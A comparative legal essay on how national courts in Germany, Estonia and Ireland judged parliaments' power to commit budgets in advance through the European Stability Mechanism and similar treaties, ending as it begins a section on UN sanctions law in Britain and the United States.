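The German parliament has more room to commit money in advance than to commit soldiers. In 2012 the Bundestag bound Germany to pay up to €190 billion to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's bailout fund. Most of that sum is callable capital, which a state pays only if the fund requests it. Thousands of citizens asked the Federal Constitutional Court to block the plan. The court allowed it, but in rulings between 2011 and 2014 it defined how far a parliament may tie its budget to later decisions by other bodies.

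### Where the fund gets its money

The ESM sells bonds to investors and lends the proceeds to members in difficulty, which have to accept economic conditions in return. Investors are willing to buy the bonds because the members have paid in some cash and promised much more. In 2012 the authorized capital was €700 billion. Members were to pay in €80 billion over several years, and the other €620 billion was callable. The fund and its temporary predecessor could together lend up to €500 billion.

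A member's share of the capital depends on its central bank's share in the European Central Bank, with a temporary discount for poorer countries. Germany's share came to €190.0248 billion, made up of €21.71712 billion in cash and €168.30768 billion in callable capital. The total was more than half of the federal government's annual spending at the time.

| | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 | 21 |
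| Authorized capital | €700 billion | €714.6747 billion |
| Paid-in capital | €80 billion | €81.6771 billion |
| Callable capital | €620 billion | €632.9976 billion |
| Germany's ceiling | €190.0248 billion | €189.4528 billion |
| Germany's share of capital and votes | 27.1464% | 26.5090% |

The newer amounts come from the ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026). The latest change followed 29 June 2026, when Bulgaria joined and subscribed about €5.3 billion (ESM 2026). The authorized capital rises automatically when a country joins, so Germany did not have to promise more capital. The ESM's *Amended Articles 8(1) and 8(2) of the Treaty* (2026), which took effect in January, gives the same German ceiling as the text that includes Bulgaria. The ceiling is slightly lower than in 2012 because some countries have lost their discount and taken over shares that Germany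 and others had carried for them.

### Who can call the capital

If the ESM makes a loss, Article 25 of its treaty requires it to use its reserve fund first, then the paid-in capital, and only then the callable capital. There are four ways to call on members for money:

- Under Article 9(1), the Board of Governors, which consists of the members' finance ministers, can call capital at any time. A single vote against blocks the call.
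- Under Article 9(2), the Board of Directors, whose members the ministers appoint, can call capital to replace paid-in capital that losses have used up. A simple majority of the votes is enough, so the others can outvote Germany.
- Under Article 9(3), the Managing Director must call capital if the fund would otherwise miss a payment to its creditors. No board votes on this, and members have seven days from receiving the demand to pay.
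- Under Article 25(2), if a member fails to pay a call by the Directors or the Managing Director, the fund sends all members a larger one. It returns the excess when the defaulting member settles its debt.

Detailed terms that the Directors adopted in October 2012 set a limit of four months for payment on calls by either board.

The Managing Director's call is a nearly pure example of pre-authorization. The trigger is narrow, one official decides whether it has occurred, and members have promised "irrevocably and unconditionally" to pay. A German minister who disagreed could not block the call. The constitutional complaints were largely about whether a parliament may agree to such an arrangement.

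### Aid to Greece and the judgment of September 2011

Greece asked for financial help in April 2010. Within a month the Bundestag had authorized guarantees totaling up to about €170 billion for loans to Greece and for a temporary rescue company, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). A group of professors and a member of the Bundestag complained to the Court that parliament was giving away control of the budget.

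Citizens cannot normally sue over how parliament spends money, so the complainants relied on Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to vote. The judges accepted that this right would lose its substance if the Bundestag gave up the powers that voters elect it to use. A voter may therefore complain that parliament has given up those powers, but not that it has agreed to bad terms. The democratic core of the right to vote is also protected by Article 79(3), which bars constitutional amendments to some principles, so even a two-thirds majority cannot authorize parliament to give up its budget power.

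On 7 September 2011 the Court dismissed the complaints, but it developed what it calls the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility. Parliament must keep control of fundamental decisions on revenue and spending, even when governments act together. It may not hand those decisions to others through vague authorizations. It also may not create permanent treaty mechanisms that amount to accepting liability for other states' decisions, especially if the consequences are hard to calculate. It must approve each large aid measure separately and keep enough influence over how the recipient uses the money.

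The judges also interpreted the EFSF law as requiring the government to obtain the consent of the Bundestag's budget committee before giving a guarantee. The statute's wording required the government only to try to reach agreement with the committee.

### The nine-member panel

In July 2011 the heads of government decided to let the EFSF buy government bonds, including from investors who already held them. Such a purchase can fail if traders hear of it beforehand, and a full session of the Bundestag is hard to keep secret. In October the Bundestag amended the law so that nine members of its budget committee could decide on its behalf in urgent or confidential cases.

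Two Social Democrats, Swen Schulz and Peter Danckert, objected that this took away their right to take part in budget decisions. The Court suspended the panel before the end of the month and, on 28 February 2012, held most of the arrangement unconstitutional. All members of the Bundestag have equal rights and duties and exercise budgetary responsibility together, normally in the full chamber. A small panel may take over only for a strong reason, and only as far as that reason requires. The judges found such a reason for secret purchases of bonds from existing holders, but did not accept that emergency measures were generally too urgent for the other members to take part.

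This rules out leaving the decision to a handful of members because the full parliament might be too slow. The nine were elected politicians from a committee that knew the subject, and they could have met within hours. But more than 600 of their colleagues would have had no vote on commitments of many billions of euros. The Bundestag can still delegate routine decisions to its budget committee, which has several dozen members and reflects the parties' relative strength.

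### Fixing the ceiling in September 2012

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved the ESM treaty by two-thirds majorities on 29 June 2012. More than 11,700 people joined a single complaint against it. They and other complainants asked for a temporary order to stop the Federal President from signing the legislation.

On 12 September the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) refused to block ratification but set two conditions. First, Germany had to ensure, in a form binding under international law, that the ceiling covered all its payment obligations under the treaty, so that no provision could require it to pay more unless its representative agreed. Second, it had to ensure that the fund's secrecy rules would not prevent the Bundestag and the Bundesrat from receiving full information.

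Article 8(5) limits each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its share of the authorized capital. However, Article 25(2) provides for larger calls on the solvent members to cover a defaulter's part, and members promise to pay the Managing Director's calls unconditionally. A creditor or another government might have argued that paying these larger calls was a separate duty on top of the limit. A German statute could not have settled the point, because the other members' rights came from the treaty.

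The finance ministry drafted a declaration, and all the members issued it on 27 September, the day the treaty entered into force. They agreed that no provision could be read as requiring a member to pay more than its share without its representative's prior agreement and "due regard to national procedures", and that the secrecy rules did not prevent members from informing their parliaments. Germany also deposited its own declaration to the same effect. This took fifteen days. Getting the other governments to agree would probably have been much harder after ratification, when they would no longer have needed Germany's signature.

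### The test of March 2014

The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) gave its final judgment on 18 March. Under its test, the Bundestag may not consent to an automatic guarantee or payment agreed between governments or at European level if it is not subject to strict requirements, has unlimited effects, and is beyond the Bundestag's control and influence once triggered.

As worded, the sentence forbids an arrangement that has all these defects together. This matters for the Managing Director's call, which Germany cannot stop once the fund is about to default. But the call depends on a defined event and cannot take Germany above its ceiling. Parliament also has a say much earlier, because the fund cannot make a loan without German agreement. The judges reasoned that the Bundestag can strongly influence the likelihood and size of later calls when it decides on the amount, terms and duration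 of each loan. For losses on the fund's own borrowing and investments, parliament can rely only on the guidelines that the boards adopt, which the judges thought was enough.

Parliament's rights to approve, refuse and monitor must become more effective as the sum grows. The Court left open whether there is also an absolute limit on the amount. If there is, a commitment would breach it only by suspending the Bundestag's budgetary autonomy for a considerable time, rather than restricting it. The breach would also have to be manifest. The legislature had concluded that Germany could bear €190 billion on top of its earlier guarantees and other international liabilities. The Court accepted this conclusion because it was not evidently wrong.

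Germany's vote mattered as much to the result as the ceiling. The Governors must agree unanimously to grant a loan or change the authorized capital, and even the emergency voting procedure for loans requires 85% of the votes cast. Most other decisions need 80%. With about 27% of the votes, Germany could block any of these decisions. The judges noted exceptions for calls to replace lost capital under Article 9(2) and for dividend payments, which need only a simple majority.

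Germany can veto decisions that require an 80% majority as long as its share stays above 20%, and its share is still well above that. If admitting new members risked lowering the share to 20%, the Court expects the government to consent to their accession only if the voting thresholds are raised. The government can insist on this because each accession also requires unanimity.

The complainants further argued that Germany might have to agree to a capital increase if the fund could not otherwise function. The judges found no such duty, since the treaty requires both a unanimous decision and national procedures before an increase takes effect. The complainants also objected that the treaty has no withdrawal clause. The judges held that the ceiling made a special right to leave unnecessary, and added that members could leave anyway. They gave little explanation for the second claim, which is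 not obvious under the Vienna Convention's narrow rule for treaties without an exit clause. The ceiling is the stronger reason, because a state that can never owe more than a known sum has less need to leave.

### A duty to be able to pay

Under Article 4(8), a member that fails to pay a capital call in full and on time loses its vote on every subject in both boards until it pays, and the fund recalculates the majorities without it. If Germany defaulted, the other members could grant new loans, set their terms and call more capital without it. They could not raise Germany's ceiling, because a capital increase still needs national procedures.

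Germany would have no quick remedy. The Governors would decide the dispute while Germany's votes were suspended. Germany could then go to the European Union's Court of Justice, but the German judges assumed that the suspension would continue during the case. Germany's veto, which had helped to make the fund constitutional, therefore depended on Germany paying its capital calls.

From this the Court concluded that the Bundestag must ensure that Germany can always meet capital calls fully and on time. This duty applies whether or not a particular call is justified, so Germany may have to pay before disputing a call. The duty is meant to ensure that a loss of votes is "reliably excluded", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's official summary, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against European Stability Mechanism and Fiscal Compact* (2014).

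The government and the Bundestag had argued that no special preparations were needed. The government considered a call for the whole €168 billion impossible because loans fall due at different times. For smaller sums, parliament could pass a supplementary budget, or the finance minister could use an emergency power under Article 112 of the Basic Law, which allows spending outside the budget when the need is unforeseen and unavoidable.

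The judges found neither method reliable in every case. The legal basis and maximum amount of a capital call are known in advance, which makes it hard to describe the need as unforeseen. The emergency power also bypasses parliament, so a supplementary budget takes precedence over it. But a supplementary budget has to pass through both chambers, and the Bundesrat may take three weeks to comment, while the most urgent call allows only seven days. The chambers might finish in a week if everyone cooperated, but nobody could guarantee that.

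Under the Court's ruling, the Bundestag must forecast realistically how likely a capital call is, when it might come and how large it might be, and must budget for any foreseeable payment. It can base the forecast on the members' debt levels and the dates when their bonds fall due. The Court did not require it to set aside €168 billion. In 2014 the Bundestag expected to pay nothing beyond the initial cash capital, and the Court accepted that.

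If the fund made a capital call that a careful forecast had missed, Germany might still have no money in the budget and only seven days to find a lawful way to pay. The judges thought a loss of Germany's vote "virtually impossible", relying partly on the Bundestag's assurance that the federal finance agency managed its cash well. According to the government, the fund also intends to warn its members early about possible losses. The arrangement looks safe enough in ordinary conditions, but it would be under most strain if several large borrowers failed at the same time.

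### How the Bundestag instructs the German representative

Germany's veto in the fund protects the Bundestag only if the German representative has to follow parliament. Under the ESM Financing Act of 2012, the full Bundestag must approve any decision to grant a loan, the loan agreement with its conditions, and any change in the authorized capital or maximum lending volume. Without that approval, the representative must vote no.

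The representative also has to attend and may not abstain without parliament's approval. This is because, under the fund's voting rules, a decision is unanimous if all the members taking part in the vote agree, and an abstention does not block it. If the representative could miss the vote or abstain, the fund could make a loan that the Bundestag had never approved.

The Act gives less important matters to the budget committee, which must approve in advance any German vote for a capital call by the Governors under Article 9(1). The full Bundestag can take over any of the committee's powers by simple majority. The complainants thought the full Bundestag should handle such calls from the start. The Bundestag's lawyers answered that a call creates no new obligation, because parliament accepted the obligation when it approved the treaty. The Court did not rule on this division of work, holding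 that voters cannot challenge how parliament allocates tasks internally. When the Managing Director makes a call, Germany has no vote for parliament to instruct, and parliament's remaining task is to ensure that the money is available.

A special committee replaces the nine-member panel for secret purchases of bonds from existing holders. The Act allows its use only when even the fact that members are meeting must stay secret, and the government must give reasons. The government must otherwise inform the Bundestag fully and as early as possible. German representatives may not rely on the fund's secrecy rules to withhold information from parliament.

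Larger changes require a federal statute, not just a resolution. If the Governors increase the authorized capital, Germany's consent takes effect only after a statute authorizes the additional money. The German representative also needs a statute before agreeing to new kinds of financial assistance. The Bundestag thus consented to a defined set of instruments and kept the power to decide on additions.

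Cyprus was an early test of the procedure. The euro area's finance ministers agreed on the outline of a rescue in March 2013. On 13 April the German finance ministry asked the Bundestag to approve the loan and the conditions already negotiated, and attached the European Commission's assessment that a Cypriot insolvency could affect the whole euro area. The Court refused to stop the vote on 17 April, and the Bundestag gave its approval the next day. The Governors approved the aid in principle on 24 April. The Bundestag took five days to decide, but most of the bargaining was over by then, and a refusal would have upset an agreement among all the governments.

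For loans, the German Act largely meets Senator Taft's objection that the executive alone would control the country's vote, because parliament decides how the minister will vote. Parliament has time to do this because the fund normally has weeks to decide on a loan. The same procedure would be of little use for a capital call that members must pay within seven days.

### The recovery fund and later rulings

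In 2020, during the pandemic, the European Union adopted a recovery fund that gave national parliaments less continuing control. The member states authorized the Commission to borrow up to €750 billion, at 2018 prices, to finance it. About half was for grants, and the Union will repay the money borrowed for them from its own budget by 2058 at the latest. If one state fails to contribute on time, the Commission may temporarily call on the others for more.

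In March 2021 the Court barred the Federal President from signing the German law approving the plan, but it lifted the bar in April. It dismissed the complaints on 6 December 2022. The borrowing was limited in amount and duration, and its only purpose was to deal with the consequences of the pandemic. The Court concluded that it did not impair the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility, even though the Bundestag does not vote on each grant as it does on each ESM loan. One judge, Peter Müller, dissented. He feared that the scheme would open the way to lasting transfers between states and thought his colleagues had retreated from serious review of the Union's powers.

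Under the 2022 judgment, limits written into the original authorization seem to matter more than later parliamentary votes. That may suit a one-off programme, where parliament can judge the whole commitment at the start. It would be risky to assume the judgment allows a permanent fund to work the same way, since a main reason for the result was that the borrowing was temporary.

Two months earlier, the judges had rejected as inadmissible a complaint by several FDP members of the Bundestag against a reform of the ESM. The reform would let the ESM lend to the euro area's common fund for failing banks. The complainants argued that the reform needed a two-thirds majority, but the judges held that they had not shown how it might violate their rights. Italy's parliament voted against ratifying the reform in December 2023.

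A November 2023 ruling on Germany's constitutional debt limit also affects how a government can prepare for later payments, although the case involved no treaty. The Bundestag had authorized extra borrowing for the pandemic in 2021 and then moved €60 billion of unused borrowing authority into a climate fund for later years. The Court declared this void, partly because parliament may use emergency borrowing powers only for the year in which it has declared an emergency. The ruling suggests that a government could not use borrowing powers left over from an earlier crisis to build a reserve for future capital calls.

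### Whether the judges were making fiscal policy

Critics of these rulings object that elected politicians should decide how much financial risk Germany takes. Both chambers had approved the ESM by two-thirds majorities, yet the Court told the government what to obtain from its treaty partners and the Bundestag what to provide for in the budget. It acted on complaints from private citizens, relying on an article about voting and a principle that no amendment can remove. Two of the judges who signed the 2014 judgment, Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff and Michael Gerhardt, had some sympathy with such objections. That January they had dissented in a case about the European Central Bank's plan to buy government bonds, arguing that the Court should not have admitted the complaints. Lübbe-Wolff warned that judges trying to protect the rule of law could exceed their powers.

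The Court responds that it leaves policy to parliament and keeps the democratic process open so that a later majority can decide differently. In the 2014 judgment, it accepted that it may not substitute its own expertise for the legislature's and that a state may bind its budget by treaty. But even a very large majority can harm its successors by accepting an unlimited liability, because those successors have no vote on the decision.

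This answer is convincing for the ceiling, the German veto and the rights to information, all of which give the Bundestag more control. It is weaker for the duty to budget, where the judges restricted parliament's choices to preserve its vote in the fund, though they softened that duty by accepting the legislature's forecast. The possible absolute limit is also unsatisfactory, because parliament cannot know where it lies before making a commitment. Still, the Court did not reduce the amount the Bundestag had agreed to risk in any of the bailout cases.

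## Estonia and Ireland: treaty commitments a small state cannot veto

The German judges accepted the ESM partly because Germany can block its loans. Most members cannot block them in an emergency, and in 2012 the courts of two such members, Estonia and Ireland, decided whether their constitutions allowed this commitment. Estonia's highest court approved it by a single vote. In Ireland the dispute was over whether a government may promise in advance how it will use its foreign policy power, which the constitution lets it use freely.

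### The emergency vote

Normally any member, even Estonia or Luxembourg, can stop an ESM loan by voting against it. Under Article 4(4) of the ESM treaty, however, 85% of the votes cast is enough to grant a loan when the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that a failure to act urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area. The ESM must then also move some of its own money into a separate reserve to cover the risks of emergency lending.

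Each member's votes in the fund are proportional to its share of the capital. In 2012 Germany, France and Italy each held more than 15%, so each could still block an emergency loan. Together with Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, they held 86.5%, enough to approve one against the wishes of the other eleven members. The first version of the treaty, signed in July 2011, required unanimity. The governments added the 85% rule before signing the revised version in February 2012.

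Estonia held a 0.1860% share. It owed €148.8 million in cash over five years and could be required to pay up to €1,153.2 million more, for a total of €1,302 million. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice put this at about 8.5% of the country's annual output, against 0.7% for its contribution to the International Monetary Fund. Estonia could therefore be outvoted on a loan and later have to help cover the losses if the borrower did not repay.

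### The Chancellor of Justice's objection

The Chancellor of Justice handles complaints against public authorities and checks whether laws comply with the constitution. Thousands of Germans brought constitutional complaints against the same treaty, but Estonians cannot bring such complaints themselves, so the challenge came from the Chancellor, Indrek Teder. He filed it on 12 March 2012, after Estonia had signed the treaty but before its parliament, the Riigikogu, had voted on it.

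The International Ombudsman Institute's *Chancellor of Justice criticizes EU emergency voting procedure* (2012) summarized Teder's complaint that Estonia might have to contribute money without any influence over who received aid or on what terms. He did not think ratification could make up for this, because the treaty describes loan conditions only in general terms, and a parliament that approved it could hardly claim to have approved each later loan. With so much money at stake, he argued, the Riigikogu needed to be able to influence the terms of each loan through the government, which it could do only if the fund could not approve a loan without Estonia's vote.

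The government replied that nobody could challenge a treaty before parliament had dealt with it. The judges disagreed because ratification does not cure an unconstitutional treaty, and once the treaty is in force the state must keep performing it while it tries to renegotiate or leave.

### How the majority reasoned

All nineteen judges of the Supreme Court of Estonia took part in *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-6-12* (2012). The majority first found that Article 4(4) interfered with the powers of parliament, the Riigikogu, which has the constitutional right and duty to set the budget and decide on the state's financial obligations. Parliament could tell the Estonian representative how to vote on an emergency loan, but the instruction might not change the outcome. The judges added that the treaty binds later parliaments more tightly than a budget does, because a new majority cannot change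 it alone.

The interference therefore needed a justification. Because the constitution lists no grounds for limiting sovereignty or democracy, the majority looked for another constitutional value to weigh against them. Voters had approved membership of the European Union in 2003, which the judges took to include consent to the euro. They reasoned that a threat to the euro area was thus also a threat to Estonia, and that a state whose revenue collapses will struggle to protect the rights its constitution guarantees. They concluded that keeping the fund able to act in a crisis was a legitimate aim.

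The judges accepted that the emergency vote would save little time. It needs fewer governments to agree, but governments obtain authority from their parliaments at the same time anyway. The majority concluded that the procedure exists for cases where some members cannot decide or do not want to help. It also noticed a mistake in the Estonian translation, which required a threat "to a significant extent". The English, German, French and Finnish texts do not include those words, and without them the emergency condition differs little from the ordinary condition for a loan. The trigger is therefore rather loose, and the main safeguard is that two institutions must agree that it has occurred.

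The majority then applied a proportionality test, which courts mostly use when a state restricts a person's rights. A measure passes if it is suitable and necessary for its aim, and reasonable given its harm and benefit.

The procedure easily met the suitability test even though, as Teder had pointed out, one large member could still block an emergency loan. The judges required only that the procedure help, not that it always work.

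On necessity, the court's majority asked whether another voting rule would have been as effective for the fund and less harmful to Estonia's parliament. The other members together held 99.814% of the votes, so a higher threshold would have helped Estonia only if it exceeded that share. This would have amounted to requiring unanimity, the problem the procedure was meant to solve. A simple-majority rule would have made the fund more effective but weakened Estonia's position further. The majority concluded that no alternative was both as effective and less harmful.

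The reasonableness test took up most of the argument. The judges thought the interference real but not serious. Experts at the Commission and the central bank would assess each case, the borrower would have to accept strict conditions, and the fund could stop paying instalments if the borrower broke them. Even with a veto, the Riigikogu would be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a borrower would repay. Callable capital was the fund's last resort, and parliament could read the audited accounts, so a call would not come as a complete surprise. The majority thought the fund was unlikely to demand the whole €1,153.2 million at once.

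### Consent at ratification and the later duty to pay

Teder had treated the treaty as one very large burden, but the majority separated parliament's acceptance of the obligation from the point when the state has to pay. By ratifying, the Riigikogu would use its financial powers, and the judges did not consider a commitment a serious interference merely because it was very large. If a call for payment came later, parliament could still choose how to raise the money. The court declined to judge that choice before parliament had made it.

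The second half of this argument is weak. Parliament could choose to borrow, tax or cut other spending, but it could not choose whether to pay. Six of the dissenting judges objected that after ratification Estonia would have no real options left, and that the money would be gone whatever its source. The first half is stronger, and the court could have rested its decision on it alone. Parliament knew the ceiling when it voted, and the court held that nobody could raise it without Estonia's consent.

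If parliament gives its real consent at ratification, it matters how well members understand what they are accepting. During the debate that followed the judgment, someone asked the chairman of the finance committee whether the emergency procedure could increase Estonia's maximum contribution. He replied that he supposed his understanding was right, and asked anyone with different information to tell him. Ginter (2013), in *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia*, counted 25 uses of "I suppose" in the answers members received at the bill's first reading.

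Under the existing rules, parliament's European affairs committee might have been the only body able to instruct the Estonian representative before an emergency vote. The court doubted that this would be constitutional if the full Riigikogu had no legal opportunity to take a position, a concern close to the one that defeated the nine-member panel in Germany. It also noted that parliament could both prescribe a vote and require the government to try to win over other members, which may be the more useful instruction for a state with 0.186% of the votes.

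### Ten votes to nine

The court dismissed the challenge by ten votes to nine. The nine judges in the minority signed opinions labelled as dissents, as did Villu Kõve, who voted with the majority but was not convinced that Estonia's liability was limited to €1,302 million. The declaration that Germany obtained that September settled this doubt for Estonia too.

The longest joint dissent came from Henn Jõks and five colleagues, who called the case the most important in the history of Estonian constitutional review and complained that the court had rushed it. They criticized the majority for finding the emergency vote suitable and necessary without analyzing how much it would help the euro area. They wrote that the government should have submitted a thorough study of the risks but had not. They also doubted that Estonia could count on help in return, because the fund lends only when the euro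 area is in danger, and trouble in an economy as small as Estonia's would not endanger it.

Tambet Tampuu agreed with most of this but also objected to the method. In his view, proportionality is a test for restrictions on individual rights, and judges should not use it to weigh a state's sovereignty against the efficiency of a fund. Jüri Ilvest thought that one parliament could not give up some sovereignty in the hope that the next would regain it. He read Article 4(4) as meaning that "what is gone is gone". Jaak Luik recalled that in 1940 Estonia's president had lawfully dismissed one government and appointed another, shortly before the country lost its independence. He suspected that the drafters of the present constitution had declared sovereignty inalienable so that officials could never again give it away by using their ordinary powers. Luik also thought it unjust that Estonians should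 guarantee the debts of countries many times richer than their own.

Ilvest and Tampuu wanted the voters to decide. Estonia's constitution bars referendums on the budget, the state's financial obligations and the ratification of treaties, but Tampuu argued that voters could instead approve an amendment to the constitution. The majority did not require an amendment for the ESM, but it warned that a further transfer of powers to the European Union would probably need the people's approval.

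### A voting rule that the court did not consider

Ginter, one of three experts who addressed the court at the hearing, found the contrast with Germany striking. The German judges approved the treaty because the Bundestag kept control of the decisions, while the Estonian judges approved it even though the Riigikogu lost some control. He found nothing in the judgment to explain why a parliament's control of the budget should matter so much more in Germany than in Estonia.

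Ginter perhaps makes the German standard sound harder for a small state to meet than it is. The test the German court settled on in 2014, after his article, rules out only payment mechanisms that combine three defects. Estonia's commitment has only one of them, and only in an emergency, when parliament cannot influence it. But the German judges might not have accepted the same treaty if Germany had had no veto.

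Ginter's better point is that, in applying the necessity test, the judges considered only rules that count votes by money. The finance minister had told them that nowhere in the financial world do pennies decide over millions. But the European Union already used a rule that required the support of a minimum number of states as well as a given share of the population. A similar rule for the ESM would have kept six governments from deciding for seventeen. Estonia would still have had no veto, but it would have had one of seventeen votes in the count of states, and small members could have defended their common interests together. When the majority reasoned that only a threshold above 99.814% would help Estonia, it treated a veto as the only useful form of influence. It is harder to say whether the alternative would have been as effective in a crisis, since it would have given opponents a second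 way to stop a loan, and the court had no evidence on it.

### Ireland: *Crotty* and a promise to consult

Irish law on advance commitments begins with the Single European Act, a treaty that the twelve members of the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, agreed in 1986. Title II amended the existing Community treaties, and Title III dealt with cooperation in foreign policy. The treaty created no fund and gave no other state a vote over Irish policy. An Irish citizen, Raymond Crotty, sued to stop the government from ratifying it.

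On 9 April 1987 the Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) rejected Raymond Crotty's challenge to the law that gave effect to Title II of the Single European Act. Irish voters had amended the constitution in 1972 to let the state join the Communities, and the judges held that this consent also covered later changes that "do not alter the essential scope or objectives" of those Communities. Title II replaced unanimity with majority voting in six instances. The original treaty already provided for some decisions to move to majority voting after a transitional period, so voters could expect the organization's methods to develop. The judges described unanimity as a valuable shield against proposals that Ireland opposed, but said majority voting helps with proposals it supports. They warned that the 1972 amendment might not allow the government to give up every remaining veto.

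The court split three to two in Crotty's favour on Title III. Under that title, the member states promised to consult one another before taking a final position on foreign policy questions of general interest, to take "full account" of their partners' views, and to avoid obstructing a consensus where possible. Chief Justice Thomas Finlay, in the minority, thought this amounted to a duty to listen. He reasoned that the other states could not override an Irish decision, and that any country that wants to cooperate must offer more than vague promises. Judge Griffin agreed and observed that the drafters had taken extreme care to leave each state free.

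The majority thought the freedom itself was at stake. Judge Walsh accepted that the constitution lets the government make treaties and conduct foreign policy, but he thought the government could not agree with other states to use its discretion only in a certain way or through certain procedures. Judge Henchy reasoned that the government must judge every foreign policy question by the common good of the Irish people, whereas Title III would make the members' common position the point of reference. Judge Hederman wrote that the organs of the state were the guardians of their powers, "not the disposers of them". The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, had approved the treaty, but only the people could consent, by amending the constitution. They did so in a referendum that May.

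Walsh thought the court had to act before ratification, because Ireland could not afterwards avoid its treaty obligations by invoking its own constitution. The Estonian judges gave much the same reason in 2012 for hearing Teder's challenge early.

The ruling left politicians free to make promises that were not legally binding. In an earlier case, *Boland v. An Taoiseach* (1974), the court had refused to interfere with the Sunningdale Agreement because it considered the agreement a statement of policy, not a treaty. Henchy likewise saw no constitutional objection to a non-binding arrangement for consultation. An Irish government could therefore keep consulting its partners, as it already did, but could not commit itself by treaty to doing so.

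Taken literally, some of the *Crotty* majority's language would make nearly every treaty unconstitutional, since a treaty always limits what a state may do later. The Estonian judges reasoned from the same point that sovereignty cannot be absolute, because Estonia had already entered into more than a thousand international agreements. *Crotty* makes more sense if the majority objected to the subject of the promise. Title III regulated how Ireland would reach decisions on matters not yet known, with no end date and as a step towards a political union, rather than committing it to any particular act. Cahill (2023), in *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, calls the case a landmark for both Irish referendum law and European integration.

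### *Pringle* and the difference between making and carrying out a policy

Twenty-five years later, Thomas Pringle, a member of the Dáil, relied on *Crotty* to challenge the ESM. Ireland's share was 1.5922%, or about €11.1 billion, so, like Estonia, it could not block an emergency loan. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-370/12, Pringle*, he argued that the government was delegating the state's sovereignty and that the Irish law on the fund transferred power from parliament to the finance minister. He also claimed that the treaty conflicted with European Union law. The High Court rejected all his claims.

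Ireland's Supreme Court dismissed Pringle's appeal on sovereignty by six votes to one on 31 July 2012, with Judge Hardiman dissenting, and gave its reasons in October. According to the summary of *Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others* (2012), Chief Justice Susan Denham applied *Crotty* but found that the decisions on which other members could outvote Ireland concerned how to implement a policy, not what the policy should be. The government had chosen the policy when it decided to join the fund on the treaty's terms. Choosing policy was within its powers, so Ireland did not need a referendum. The court referred the questions of EU law to the Union's Court of Justice but refused to delay ratification in the meantime. The Court of Justice dismissed Pringle's arguments in November.

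It looks odd that Title III required the people's consent when the ESM treaty did not. Title III mainly obliged Ireland to consult and to seek agreement, and no one could outvote Ireland under it. Under the ESM treaty, other governments could approve a loan against Ireland's wishes and leave it liable for billions.

In Ireland, therefore, neither the size of a commitment nor the lack of a veto makes it unconstitutional. On Denham's reasoning, the government may commit the state to a policy it has already chosen, even if others later decide when and how to carry it out. In the ESM treaty, the members had settled the fund's purpose, its instruments and the most each of them could owe. The Dáil also had to approve the treaty's terms before it could bind the state, as Article 29 of the Irish constitution requires for any treaty involving a charge on public funds. But the government may not by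 itself accept obligations to other states about how it will form its future policies.

This distinction is clear for a capital call, where the fund runs short and the state pays a sum it has already promised. It is less clear for the loan that comes first. Deciding whether to lend tens of billions to a government in trouble, and what reforms to demand in return, looks very much like making policy, and the emergency vote exists for occasions when the members disagree about that decision. Denham's answer has to be that Ireland accepted such disagreements as part of the policy when it joined. That is reasonable while the treaty limits what the majority can do, but it would be much less so if the members could vote to give the fund new purposes or raise Ireland's share without its agreement.

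### *Costello* and the power to refuse an award

A defined commitment can still fail in Ireland if it takes too much away from the Irish courts. CETA, the trade agreement between the European Union and Canada, lets Canadian investors claim damages from member states in special tribunals. Another member of the Dáil, Patrick Costello of the Green Party, argued that Ireland could not constitutionally ratify the agreement. The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2021, holding that the agreement did not transfer sovereignty unconstitutionally (Debevoise, 2022).

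The Supreme Court of Ireland reversed that decision on 11 November 2022. *Costello -v- The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General* (2022) held, by four votes to three, that the constitution barred the government and the Dáil from ratifying the agreement. The European Union's Court of Justice had found the agreement compatible with EU law three years earlier, but that did not settle whether Ireland's constitution allowed ratification.

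The bar on ratification applied only under Irish law as it then stood. Transnational Dispute Management's *Costello v The Government of Ireland* (2022) reports that the judges also held, by six to one, that ratification would become lawful if parliament amended the Arbitration Act 2010. The amendment would allow the High Court to refuse to enforce an award that conflicted with Ireland's constitutional identity or its obligations under European Union law. All seven judges wrote separately, and the majorities differed from issue to issue. Doyle, in *Costello versus Government of Ireland*, explains that three of the four judges who ruled against ratification thought this amendment would be enough to make it lawful, while the three in the minority had not thought an amendment necessary.

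The judges who proposed this remedy were prepared to let an international tribunal decide claims against Ireland and order it to pay damages. The remedy suggests they were troubled that its awards would take effect inside the country without an Irish court being able to refuse the rare one that undermined the constitution. The ESM's ceiling gives equivalent protection, but no one can put a similar figure on an investor's claim before a dispute arises, so the judges looked for a check when awards are enforced.

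Amending an Irish statute solves the problem only in domestic law. If the High Court refused to enforce an award, Ireland would probably still owe the money under the agreement, and the investor could try to collect it in another country. In 1987, Henchy pointed towards a safer solution when he objected that Title III contained no exception for cases where Ireland's constitutional obligations required one. If a treaty allows a state to refuse on constitutional grounds, the other parties have accepted that risk in advance, and a refusal does not breach the treaty. However, they are less likely to agree to such an exception, because they cannot know how often a national court will find constitutional grounds to refuse.

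## United Kingdom and United States: sanctions ordered by the Security Council

The Irish judges in *Costello* wanted a national court to be able to refuse an international award. British judges had faced a similar problem twelve years earlier in sanctions law, where a Security Council decision can cut a person in London off from his own bank account. Congress and the British Parliament had given domestic consent to such decisions in statutes passed in 1945 and 1946, when both were thinking mainly of sanctions against aggressive states.

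Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order measures short of armed force, such as trade embargoes, and Article 25 obliges members to carry them out. These duties fall on governments, so a British bank or an American importer has to obey only if domestic law requires it.

### Two standing powers

In Britain, section 1 of the *United Nations Act 1946* applies whenever the Council calls on the government to take measures under Article 41. Ministers may then make whatever provision seems to them "necessary or expedient" for applying the measures effectively, including criminal penalties. They act by Order in Council, a legal instrument that the monarch issues on their advice. They must show the order to Parliament afterwards, but Parliament does not vote on it. A member who supported the bill praised its "combination of speed and authority".

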